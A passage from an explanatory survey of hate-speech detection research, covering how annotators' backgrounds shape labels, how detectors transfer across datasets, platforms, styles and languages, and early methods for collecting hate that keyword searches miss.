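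Sampling, as well as annotation, may cause classifiers to flag African American English more often. In Davidson's dataset, the estimated probability that a tweet is in this dialect correlates at 0.42 with the label "offensive" but at −0.06 with "hate speech". Annotators therefore did not favour the hate label for tweets in this dialect, yet the classifier trained on their labels applied it to Black-aligned tweets 2.6 times as often as to white-aligned tweets. Keyword sampling probably explains much of this, because the training data contained almost no everyday conversation and some of the lexicon terms used to collect it are more common in this dialect. In Founta's dataset, the correlations are 0.36 for "abusive" and 0.14 for "hateful", so the hate label follows dialect more closely there.

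The best evidence that annotators affect the labels comes from an experiment that changed only what they were told about a tweet. They were significantly less likely to call it offensive when told that it was probably written in African American English. At least some of the offensive labels must therefore have come from annotators not knowing the dialect or not thinking about it.

### Stricter and more lenient groups

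By 2021 researchers were asking annotators about themselves. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a fairly small study by Larimore and colleagues (2021) found that white and non-white annotators rated tweets differently, especially tweets about police brutality, anti-racist politics and Black history. For a much larger study, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The participants rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan in batches of 20. Five people rated each comment on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic".

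They then estimated how each trait changed the odds that a participant would rate a comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of that rating. The last column of the table applies each estimate to a hypothetical person who would otherwise flag 20% of comments (odds of 0.25).

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by | Share flagged, from 20% |
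|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| Female | Male | 0.95 (not significant) | 19% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

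A panel of very religious people would rate the same comments as considerably more toxic than a panel of people for whom religion is unimportant. Personal history had more influence than race. People who had been targets flagged more comments, while people who had only seen others attacked flagged fewer, perhaps because they had become used to it. The survey asked about these experiences after the rating task, so what participants had just read may have influenced their answers.

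The sample exaggerates disagreement because Kumar and colleagues used Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, to choose extra comments of the kind that had divided people in a pilot. The results are also averages, so they don't show which comments each group flagged. Very religious participants and LGBTQ+ participants were both strict, but they may have objected to different things. Religious participants, for instance, were especially likely to mark profanity and threats.

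### Political attitudes and the content of the posts

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) separated three kinds of post that Kumar's averages combine. They showed 641 Americans 15 posts: five with anti-Black content, five in African American English, and five that contained swearwords but attacked nobody. Participants rated how offensive and how racist each post seemed to them, without being given definitions of either term. They also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

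Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less racist than liberals did. The correlation was −0.44, so about 19% of the variation in ratings was associated with politics. Participants with more racist beliefs also rated the posts as less racist, with a stronger correlation of −0.57. The link is not very surprising, because some of the posts express the resentments that the racist beliefs scale measures, such as the complaint that there is no white history month. People who agree with that complaint are unlikely to call it racist. Black participants found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 on a five-point scale), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

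The pattern reversed for the other posts. Conservatives found harmless swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.17) and were slightly more likely to call posts in African American English racist (0.08, just short of statistical significance). Black and white participants' ratings of the posts in African American English did not differ significantly, so recruiting more Black annotators would not necessarily correct dialect bias.

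These results could depend on the particular posts, since there were only five of each kind. A second study therefore had 173 people rate 571 posts from existing datasets. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist, and the difference was largest for posts that used the n-word in its reclaimed form. Annotators with high scores for racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings. Political leaning was no longer significantly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts, so the evidence for that link is weaker than the first study suggests.

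*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), a study of posts about the 2024 US presidential election, seems to contradict these findings. Thirty-four crowd workers labelled a random sample of 1,000 posts from X containing the words "election" and "2024", with three workers labelling each post. Annotators further to the right were more likely to label a post as hate speech, with a rank correlation of about 0.14.

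| Posts | Judgement | Association with being more conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black posts (Sap and colleagues, first study) | Racist | −0.44 |
| Anti-Black posts (same study) | Offensive | −0.37 |
| Swearing without a target (same study) | Offensive | +0.17 |
| African American English (same study) | Racist | +0.08, not quite significant |
| Election posts (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues) | Hate speech | About +0.14 |

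Differences in content could explain the change of direction. The election workers' definition of hate speech covered both hostility based on identity and false statements that damage someone's reputation, so a false accusation against a candidate counts even if it mentions no protected group. People are probably quicker to see an accusation as false and damaging when it concerns a politician they support. Many election posts insult politicians, and some contain swearing, which conservatives in the earlier study found more offensive. Posts attacking Black people probably make up a much smaller share of the sample.

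The mix of posts in a dataset can change the average difference between conservative and liberal annotators, even if their opinions of each post stay the same. Suppose conservatives flag 10 percentage points fewer anti-Black posts than liberals do, and 10 points more insults against politicians. In a dataset with 80% anti-Black posts and 20% political insults, conservatives would flag 6 points fewer posts overall. If the proportions were reversed, they would flag 6 points more, and if the proportions were equal, there would be no difference. This kind of cancellation may explain the lack of a difference between conservatives and liberals in Kumar's large mixed sample.

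This explanation remains untested because the election study does not break down the hate labels by target. Only six of the 34 workers were conservative or very conservative, so one or two unusually strict people could have produced the study's finding. The significance tests also treat about 3,000 judgements as independent, although each worker made about 88 of them. A better test would have the same annotators rate both kinds of post under a single definition.

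Annotators' attitudes may also carry over into tools trained on their labels. Sap and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with the racism ratings of two sets of annotators. The correlation was 0.29 for annotators who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 for those who scored low. Neither is strong, and the difference between them just missed statistical significance.

### Insiders and outsiders

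Goyal and colleagues compared how members of two targeted groups and a control group rated the same 25,500 news comments. The raters were Americans aged 18 to 35 who identified as African American, as LGBTQ+, or, in the control group, as neither. Five people from each group rated each comment. A third of the comments mentioned LGBTQ+ people, a third mentioned African Americans, and a third mentioned neither.

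In Goyal's study, the groups hardly differed on average. The LGBTQ+ group's odds of giving a more toxic rating were about 1.05 times the control group's, so if the control group called 20% of comments toxic, the LGBTQ+ group would call about 21% toxic. The African American group did not differ significantly from the control group. The gaps were larger for threats, where the African American group's odds were about 1.4 times the control group's. Kumar's overall figure for LGBTQ+ participants was 1.64, compared with Goyal's 1.05. Study design may explain some of this difference, since Goyal's raters first had to pass a test with answers set by the researchers, which would have brought their standards closer together.

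Small average differences can hide disagreement about particular comments. On a four-point scale, the African American group's mean rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ+ group's did on 12.5%. The differences went in both directions about equally often. One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and his victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter said sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did, presumably because they took it as a criticism of racism.

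These examples come from the hundred comments with the largest differences, and chance accounts for part of the 12%. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of about one point, two groups of five people from the same population will differ by a point or more on about 11% of comments. By design, about 67% of all the comments mentioned one of the identities. Goyal and colleagues point out that the share was 71% among comments with large differences and about 49% among those on which the groups' averages matched exactly. The comments with large differences are therefore close to the overall figure. The exact matches are further from it, and probably include many bland comments that nobody found toxic.

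In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to eight target groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. They recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 posts and collected six ratings per post, three from members of the target group and three from outsiders. About a third of the posts are statements from Toxigen, an earlier collection of machine-generated text about minorities. The rest place the same kind of statement in a conversation written by the language model GPT-4o.

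Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than insiders did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Disagreements about posts on Latino, Mexican and Muslim people were more evenly split between the two directions. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become especially alert to harm against some groups and so overestimate it. There is no general rule that outsiders miss hate or exaggerate it.

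The figure of 27.5% is weaker evidence of an identity effect than it appears, because even people in the same group often disagreed, with alpha for the eight groups ranging from 0.30 to 0.47. Suppose each post has its own probability of a toxic vote, these probabilities follow a beta distribution (a common choice for modelling proportions), and 40% of votes are toxic, roughly as in this dataset. With alphas in that range, two panels of three people from the same population would reach different majority verdicts on about 18% to 26% of posts. The consistent direction of the differences for particular target groups is better evidence that group membership matters. Later regression studies examined how much of the overall variation annotators' backgrounds explain.

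Adding the surrounding conversation reduced disagreement between insiders and outsiders for posts about Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. The posts and conversations are synthetic, so it isn't clear how well these patterns would hold for real exchanges.

Nearly all of this research compares Americans with other Americans, but Lee and colleagues (2024) found substantial disagreement between annotators from different countries. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) attributes this disagreement to different readings of sarcasm and personal views on divisive topics. This matters for English-language datasets such as Founta's, which had many annotators from Venezuela.

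### Whether insiders are the better judges

Goyal and colleagues argue that the people a comment is about should have more say in whether it is toxic, because they are the ones it hurts. ModelCitizens goes further and treats insiders' labels as correct. Its annotators judged whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Insiders have an advantage on that question because outsiders have to guess how other people would react. Insiders may also recognise references, dialect or sarcasm that outsiders misread, as the dialect experiment and the "not brown enough" comment suggest.

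Judging whether a post breaks a platform's written rule is a different task. None of these studies compared insiders' and outsiders' labels against an agreed standard for that task, so differences between the labels can't show which group makes fewer errors. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate detector on each group's ratings and tested all three on other datasets. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic post above a random harmless one. On HateCheck's test cases, the detector trained on the LGBTQ+ group's ratings scored highest at 0.79, followed by the control group's at 0.75 and the African American group's at 0.71. On comments from the same source as the training data, the order was reversed, with the African American group's detector at 0.91, the control group's at 0.90 and the LGBTQ+ group's at 0.87. The annotators who labeled the test data weren't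 selected by identity, and a higher score means closer agreement with them.

Treating insiders as the standard is also difficult when they disagree with each other. Chance and colleagues studied reclaimed slurs, which the people they once demeaned now use among themselves, often to show solidarity. They recruited 21 annotators through networks for Black, queer and female researchers in AI, and each annotator chose a slur reclaimed by their own community: the n-word, the f-word used against gay men, or the b-word. The annotators labelled 100 posts for each slur, without training.

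Agreement between annotators, measured by alpha, did not exceed 0.33 for any question about any slur. Annotators agreed most on whether the word was derogatory, with alphas of 0.33 for the b-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.19 for the n-word. On whether and how the word was reclaimed, alpha was between 0.05 and 0.18. Two readers disagreed about a tweet on women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Interviews with seven of the annotators suggested that upbringing and personal history with a word also shaped how they read it.

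The sample is small and deliberately unrepresentative, and the posts were hard to judge. Some used the b-word for a dog or the f-word for a cigarette. Alpha was −0.06 on whether to report posts with the n-word if the author was not Black, perhaps because nearly everyone gave the same answer, as with the scam labels in the Twitter audit. Still, the annotators had similar professional backgrounds and were interested in the subject, which should have made agreement easier. Another panel from the same community could easily have produced different majority labels.

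Some of the uncertainty arises because the posts don't show who wrote them. Annotators were asked twice whether they would report each post, once assuming that the author belonged to the community and once assuming that the author did not. They were generally less willing to report posts containing the n-word or the f-word when they imagined an insider. Perspective gives a text the same score whoever wrote it. For the n-word, the average gap between its identity attack score and the share of annotators who would report the post was 0.42 when the author was assumed to be Black and 0.14 when not. Its scores are therefore much closer to how these annotators would treat the word from an outsider, and are likely to penalise Black users who use it among themselves.

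## Models tested on other datasets and platforms, 2018–2026

A cross-dataset test trains a detector on one dataset and tests it on another that different people collected and labelled. Researchers began running these tests regularly in 2018. Yin and Zubiaga compared about a dozen of the studies in 2021. Most used the Waseem and Hovy tweets, so the early evidence on transfer relies on a dataset with unusually narrow topics and few tweet authors. These tests are now routine. *xList-Hate* (2026), for example, trains a checklist-based detector on one dataset, tests it on others without further adjustment, and uses a small dataset, ETHOS, only for testing.

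Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, ran one of the first broad comparisons. They trained four detector designs from earlier papers on each of four datasets: Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, Davidson's tweets, the Waseem and Hovy tweets, and a small set of tweets about refugees and Muslims. When the training and test posts came from the same dataset, the four designs performed similarly, with macro-averaged F1 between 0.85 and 0.87 on the Wikipedia comments and between 0.63 and 0.70 on Davidson's tweets. No detector scored above 0.51 when tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. They concluded that the data and labels matter more than the design of the detector.

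One of the lowest macro-averaged F1 scores, 0.11, came from a detector trained on Davidson's tweets and tested on the Wikipedia comments, about 12% of which were attacks. Flagging every comment would also have scored 0.11, and flagging none would have scored 0.47. A score that low means the detector must have flagged nearly nine in ten of the harmless comments. Another detector, trained on the tweets about refugees and Muslims, scored 0.48 on Davidson's tweets, about what flagging nothing would score.

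Gröndahl and colleagues also ran five of the trained detectors on tweets that Davidson's annotators had called offensive but not hateful. Four flagged between 60% and 77% of these tweets as hate. The fifth flagged only 11%, because its small vocabulary lacked over 40% of the words in a typical tweet and it had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text.

### Reading a results matrix

Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019), in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used a stronger model, BERT, and four English Twitter datasets: Waseem and Hovy, Davidson, Founta, and OLID, which has 14,100 tweets labelled offensive or not. They merged each dataset's labels into abusive and not abusive, so the study tests detection of abuse in general, not only hate speech. Only 17 racist tweets were still available when they downloaded the Waseem and Hovy dataset, so its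 abusive tweets were almost all sexist.

Each row of the table shows one trained detector, and each column shows one test set. The scores are macro-averaged F1.

| Trained on | Share abusive | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 26% | **0.88** | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Davidson | 83% | 0.69 | **0.94** | 0.92 | 0.68 |
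| Founta | 32% | 0.60 | 0.76 | **0.93** | 0.74 |
| OLID | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.92 | **0.77** |

Bold scores are for detectors tested on the dataset they were trained on. Some test sets are easier than others, so comparing scores along a row can mislead. For example, the OLID detector's rise from 0.77 on its own test set to 0.92 on Founta's doesn't show that it works better on new data. Scores in the same column share a test set. On Founta's tweets, the detectors trained on Davidson and OLID came within 2 points of the one trained on Founta. On Davidson's tweets, the detector trained on Waseem and Hovy scored 41 points lower than the one trained on Davidson, and not far above the 0.45 a program would get by flagging everything.

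The good results on Founta's tweets are weak evidence that a model can detect hate speech, because about 85% of the abusive tweets in that dataset are labelled "abusive" and only 15% "hateful". In Davidson's dataset, 93% of the tweets counted as abusive are offensive and 7% are hateful. A detector that recognises swearing and insults will therefore do well on both. When Swamy and colleagues tested an OLID-trained detector on each class separately, it flagged 97% of the tweets labelled "abusive" in Founta's dataset and 78% of those labelled "hateful", but only 43% of the sexist tweets from Waseem and Hovy. It also flagged 9% of Founta's harmless tweets and 31% of Davidson's, all of which contain a term from the Hatebase lexicon.

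Swamy and colleagues concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better, because models trained on Davidson's dataset did well on unfamiliar data. With only four datasets, something else about Davidson's tweets could easily explain this. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko later varied the share of toxic posts in a single dataset, in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020). A detector trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments caught more abuse on Twitter than one trained on ten harmless comments for every toxic one, but it also flagged more harmless tweets. Macro-averaged F1 was almost the same, at 0.896 and 0.899. Tripling the size of a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments made no difference either. The share of abuse in the training data therefore seems to affect mainly how readily a detector flags posts,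 which users can also adjust by changing its cutoff.

### Posts, definitions and platform style

A detector can lose accuracy on another dataset for three reasons. The posts may be about other topics or attack other groups. The guidelines may define hate speech differently, so the same post would get a different label. People on the other platform may also write differently, with longer posts, other slang or other conventions. These problems need different remedies, since training on more varied posts would help with unfamiliar topics but not with a different definition of hate speech.

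To separate these causes, researchers need to change one and keep the other two fixed. They can measure the effect of topic by training a model on some topics within a dataset and testing it on others. They can measure the effect of the definition by having the same posts labelled under two sets of guidelines, and the effect of platform style by applying one set of guidelines to posts about similar subjects from two platforms.

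Most tests described as cross-platform change the platform, the subjects and the label definition together. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained BERT on 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions, where annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a conversation. They tested it on tweets from the Founta dataset and the Waseem and Hovy dataset. Despite all three changes, macro-averaged F1 was 0.89 on both Wikipedia and Twitter.

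The detector's accuracy varied widely between kinds of abuse. It caught 94% of Founta's abusive tweets, 62% of the hateful ones, 35% of the racist tweets from Waseem and Hovy and 26% of the sexist ones. It recognised 96% of the harmless tweets. The overall score was high because 72% of the abusive posts in the test set belonged to Founta's "abusive" class. The detector caught only about 45% of the other abusive posts.

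Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then isolated the effect of topic. They sorted the Wikipedia comments into 20 topics with a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Eleven of these topics, with 54% of the comments, were specific to Wikipedia, such as editing and deleting articles. Removing the harmless comments on these topics from the training data raised the share of hateful tweets caught from 62% to 67%, of racist tweets from 35% to 40%, and of sexist tweets from 26% to 30%. The detector also made slightly fewer errors on harmless tweets, and its score on Wikipedia did not fall. The gains were at most 5 points, compared with a 68-point gap between the shares of abusive and sexist tweets caught.

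Definitions may explain part of that gap, since sexism and rudeness are different things. Swearing also explains some of it, because the detector trained on Wikipedia mostly recognised strong language when applied to Twitter. One of the 20 topics consisted almost entirely of swearwords and insults. On that topic, the detector caught at least 99% of the tweets in every abusive class, including the sexist and racist ones, but it also wrongly flagged 74% of the few harmless tweets.

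Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2021) compared four kinds of model on nine datasets after merging similar classes, such as "sexism" in one dataset and "misogyny" in another. Detectors trained on broad classes such as "toxic", "offensive" or "abusive" tended to transfer better than those trained on hate speech. Yin and Zubiaga suggest that researchers find it harder to agree on what hate speech is than on what offensive language is. That is plausible, but swearing may also contribute, since it is more common in the broad classes and easy to recognise in any dataset.

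An earlier study by Fortuna and colleagues represented each class by the average of its word vectors, lists of numbers that encode how words are used. Davidson's hate class was far from Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism classes and relatively close to HatEval's hateful class. Classes with the same name can therefore contain quite different posts. But word vectors reflect topic as well as definition, so the distances do not show whether the classes differ in topic or in definition.

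Researchers introduce further differences in definition when they convert labels to a common scheme. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) standardised 13 datasets in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, and *Self-Train, Then Buy* (2026) adapts detectors to new datasets using Davidson, HatEval and HateXplain, a set of posts from Twitter and Gab. These two studies and the two earlier ones all include Davidson's tweets, but each treats the offensive class differently.

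| Study | Davidson's tweets counted as hateful | Counted as not hateful | Left out | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Hate speech | Offensive and neither | None | 6% |
| Swamy and colleagues | Hate speech and offensive | Neither | None | 83% |
| Antypas and Camacho-Collados | Hate speech | Neither | Offensive | 25% |
| *Self-Train, Then Buy* | Hate speech, and offensive with at least one vote for hate | Neither | Other offensive tweets | About half |

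As in Jaf and Barakat's comparison, these choices change how hard the dataset is. The best detector in Gröndahl's study scored 0.70 on Davidson's tweets, where it had to tell hateful tweets from offensive ones. Swamy's detector scored 0.94 when both counted as abusive. Swamy used BERT, a better model, but Gröndahl's comparison suggests that the model alone would not explain a 24-point gap. Scores from different studies on "the Davidson dataset" are therefore not comparable unless the studies converted the labels in the same way. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) still merges classes, counting offensive posts as hate in three of its sixteen datasets, and warns that this is a simplification.

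Platform style is the hardest of the three to assess. Detectors can fail badly without a change of platform. Losses reached 41 points among Swamy's four datasets, which all came from Twitter. Antypas and Camacho-Collados found that a detector trained on one dataset of sexist tweets had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.87 on that dataset but 0.52 on Waseem's activist-labelled tweets, most of whose hateful examples are also sexist. The platform and the kind of hate were the same, so the loss must come from how the teams found and labelled the tweets. A change of platform also does not always cause a large loss. The detector trained on Wikipedia comments caught 94% of Founta's abusive tweets, although Wikipedia comments are on average about four times as long as tweets.

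Researchers can hold the labelling guidelines fixed by training and testing on different parts of one dataset. Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, built a dataset covering five subjects (religion, gender, race, politics and sports) so that they could train on one subject and test on another, which they distinguish from transfer between datasets by different teams. Their design isolates the effect of subject, but not of platform. HateXplain, with posts from Twitter and Gab, and Measuring Hate Speech, with comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, each apply one labelling scheme to several platforms. Training on one platform and testing on another within either dataset would remove differences in guidelines, although the subjects might still differ.

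### From explicit to implicit hate

Hate speech can also vary in style within a platform. Detectors that rely on strong language should have trouble with implicit hate, which uses stereotypes, irony or coded language. In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) used four datasets that each contain both explicit and implicit hate. They trained detectors on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate, then did the reverse.

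BERT trained on explicit hate in the IsHate dataset had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.69 and an F1 of 0.82 on the implicit posts. On AbuseEval, a relabelled version of OLID, its recall was again 1.00, but its precision was 0.14 and its F1 was 0.25. Three other language models had the same scores on AbuseEval. All four models were probably flagging every post, which produces this pattern. If so, the difference between 0.82 and 0.25 reflects only the share of hateful posts in each test set. The expected failure was the opposite, since a detector that depends on slurs should miss posts without them.

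BERT trained on implicit hate missed more than half of the explicit hate in two datasets, with a recall of 0.49 on IsHate and 0.44 on AbuseEval. Its precision on both was 0.98 or more. On the other two datasets, recall was 0.77 and 0.88. Zhao and colleagues take both patterns as evidence that the models learn style instead of hateful intent.

Their own detector, CADET, tries to separate the two. It divides its internal representation of a post into parts for the writer's motive, the target, the style and the platform context. It then predicts hate from the motive alone, and training penalises it if the prediction changes when the style is switched from explicit to implicit. In transfer from explicit to implicit hate, CADET's F1 ranged from 0.67 to 0.96 across the four datasets. The F1 of 0.67, on AbuseEval, is a real improvement, because precision rose from 0.14 to 0.68.

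The most impressive figure, an F1 of 0.99 on AbuseEval in the opposite direction, is less convincing. When Zhao and colleagues removed parts of CADET's training to see what each contributed, recall on this test varied from 0.54 to 1.00, but precision stayed at 0.97 or 0.98. This pattern would occur if about 98% of the test posts were hateful, in which case a model that flagged every post would also get an F1 of 0.99.

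In a smaller experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to reword 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets so that they expressed the same hostility towards the same group without slurs or open insults. On the 375 reworded tweets kept after human checks, CADET, trained only on explicit hate, had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the next best detector and 0.56 for HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on abusive text. Because the message stays the same, this is better evidence about style than the comparison between datasets, though people who write implicit hate may not write like GPT-4.

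### Moving between languages

Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, tried to measure how much performance a model loses from a change of dataset and how much from a change of language. They trained a multilingual version of BERT on OLID, which is in English, and tested it on MLMA, which has English, French and Arabic tweets. The macro-averaged F1 was 0.795 on OLID, 0.431 on MLMA's English tweets, 0.366 on the French ones and 0.254 on the Arabic ones. They attributed the first drop, of 0.364, to the dataset, and the smaller further drops of 0.065 for French and 0.177 for Arabic to language.

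The "dataset effect" combines differences in posts, definitions and class balance. Only 11.8% of MLMA's English tweets are inoffensive under the paper's conversion, which counts every label except "normal" as offensive. Because the inoffensive class is so small, a few wrongly flagged or missed tweets change its F1 a lot. The detector caught 67.9% of the offensive tweets in OLID, and its F1 of 0.795 implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the inoffensive ones. The table shows what it would score on MLMA if both error rates stayed the same.

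| MLMA test set | Share inoffensive | Expected F1 with unchanged error rates | Actual F1 | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.8% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| French | 20.4% | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Arabic | 27.3% | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Class balance alone would lower the English F1 score from 0.795 to about 0.61, which is half of the drop attributed to the dataset. After adjusting for class balance, changing the dataset lowers the score by about 0.18, and changing the language lowers it by a further 0.13 for French and 0.29 for Arabic. For Arabic, language then appears to matter more than the dataset, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. The calculation is rough, but it shows that F1 scores from test sets with different class balances cannot simply be subtracted.

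In a much larger study, *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) avoid most of this problem by using roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts. They trained LLaMA-3-8B, an open language model from 2024, separately on each of 14 languages and tested each version on all 14. Macro-averaged F1 was between 0.75 and 0.96 when the training and test languages were the same, but varied widely for other pairs. The model trained on Urdu scored 0.85 on Hindi, the same as the model trained on Hindi. The model trained on English scored 0.78 on French and 0.69 on German, compared with 0.94 and 0.90 for the models trained on those languages. The model trained on Chinese scored only 0.38 on Arabic.

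To find out what predicted good transfer, Bokaei and colleagues calculated rank correlations over the 182 pairs of different languages. Similarity in grammar and other structural features had the strongest correlation with F1, at 0.46. The correlation was 0.35 for overlap in the years of collection and −0.19 for difference in dataset size. Their reading of individual posts suggested that open, aggressive hate transfers even between distant languages, while sarcasm and historical references often do not.

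Similar languages in this study often have similar datasets. The English, French, German and Spanish posts all come from compilations by the same earlier project, and the English and French datasets have identical definitions and label schemes. Shared guidelines could therefore explain some of the transfer attributed to language similarity. Each language also appears in 26 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the very small p-values make the correlations look more certain than they are.

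XHate-999, a test collection used in *Vicinal Risk Minimization for Few-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer in Abusive Language Detection* (2023), contains English posts from Fox News comments, Twitter, Facebook and Wikipedia, with translations into Albanian, Croatian, German, Russian and Turkish. Because every version contains the same posts, different topics or labelling guidelines cannot be the reason if a detector does worse in German than in English. However, translated abuse may not resemble what people write in German.

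### Whether pooling datasets helps

If each dataset covers only some topics and kinds of hate, training on many at once should produce a detector that transfers better. Antypas and Camacho-Collados tested this by combining 13 datasets after removing duplicates and posts that were not English tweets. They trained four language models on all of the roughly 58,000 training tweets, on a balanced sample of them, and on single datasets. For each model, the sample was the same size as the best single dataset, about 1,100 to 5,300 tweets. The table gives the mean macro-F1 across 12 test sets.

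| Language model | Whole pool | Small sample from the pool | Best single dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| TimeLMs | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

The small samples did better than single datasets of the same size, so variety helps as well as quantity. But much of the gain may come from training on tweets collected with the same search terms and labeled under the same guidelines as the test tweets. The pool includes training tweets from every dataset in the test, while a single dataset matches only one of the 12 test sets. The balanced samples had a larger share of hateful tweets than the single datasets, which could also have helped.

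On a dataset covering prejudice against East Asian people during the pandemic, the best detectors trained on a single dataset scored between 0.10 and 0.20, while those trained on the whole pool scored between 0.49 and 0.68. However, 97% of the tweets in the converted version are labelled hateful, so flagging every tweet would score 0.49, and the pooled BERT detector did no better. It may have learned only that tweets about China and the virus were nearly always labelled hateful.

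The fairest test used tweets that Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected from outside the pool on two awareness days in 2022, one for women's rights and one against homophobia, transphobia and biphobia. RoBERTa scored 0.78 when trained on the small pooled sample, 0.56 on the whole pool and 0.54 on the best single dataset. The small sample was also best for the other three language models. This suggests that pooling helps on new data and that a balanced mixture may matter more than size. But the test had only 171 tweets, 20 of them hateful, and a single annotator labelled them all.

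Pooling training data across languages can also lower performance. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one model on all 14 languages, F1 rose for seven languages and fell for the other seven, and the average fell from 0.85 to 0.82. Spanish rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but Persian fell from 0.80 to 0.64 and Malay from 0.78 to 0.62. Using the same number of posts from each language hardly changed the average. Pooling only languages that had transferred well to each other raised it to 0.88. They chose these groups using scores from the first experiment, so part of that gain could come from the selection.

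Pooling can also help a detector keep its performance on old data when a team adapts it to new data. Ren and colleagues trained their OLID detector further on 500 tweets from MLMA. Its score on MLMA's English tweets rose from 0.43 to 0.51, but its score on OLID fell from 0.80 to an average of 0.44 over three runs (0.25, 0.37 and 0.69). When they mixed OLID tweets into the training data and used far more of MLMA, the detector improved by at least as much on MLMA's English tweets and still scored between 0.75 and 0.76 on OLID. A platform that updates its detector with new posts alone may therefore make it perform much worse on the kind of posts it was first trained on.

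Synthetic posts are a newer way to add variety. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a dataset of posts that language models wrote in the voices of invented people. A detector trained on it had an F1 of 0.90 on HateBenchSet, which is also machine-written, but 0.71 on the human-written posts in HateXplain. The two test sets use different labelling schemes, so the 19-point gap cannot be attributed to machine-written style alone.

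## New ways to collect the hate that keywords miss, 2020–2026

Combining existing datasets adds variety but can't supply kinds of hate that none of them contains. Starting in 2020, several teams tried to fill these gaps by changing how they chose real posts or by having people or language models write new ones.

### Letting many detectors choose the posts

Researchers who evaluate search engines face a similar problem, because only a few documents in a huge collection are relevant to a query. They run many search programs and have people judge only the documents that at least one program ranks highly, a method they call pooling. Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, applied it to Twitter:

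1. Collect a large random sample of tweets, without any keyword filter.
2. Train five kinds of classifier, from simple word-based ones to BERT, on each of five existing datasets. This gives 25 detectors.
3. Score every tweet with every detector, and add a tweet to the pool if any detector scores it above a threshold.
4. Draw tweets at random from the pool for people to label.

Labelling only the top-scoring tweets turned up less varied hate than the random draw did. Three crowd workers read each tweet, highlighted any wording that demeaned a group or incited violence, identified the group, and then said whether the tweet was hateful. The final dataset has 4,725 tweets, 14.1% of them hateful.

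To measure coverage, the team checked the hateful tweets against a list of slurs and swearwords:

relative coverage = 100 × (hateful tweets without a listed word) / (hateful tweets with a listed word)

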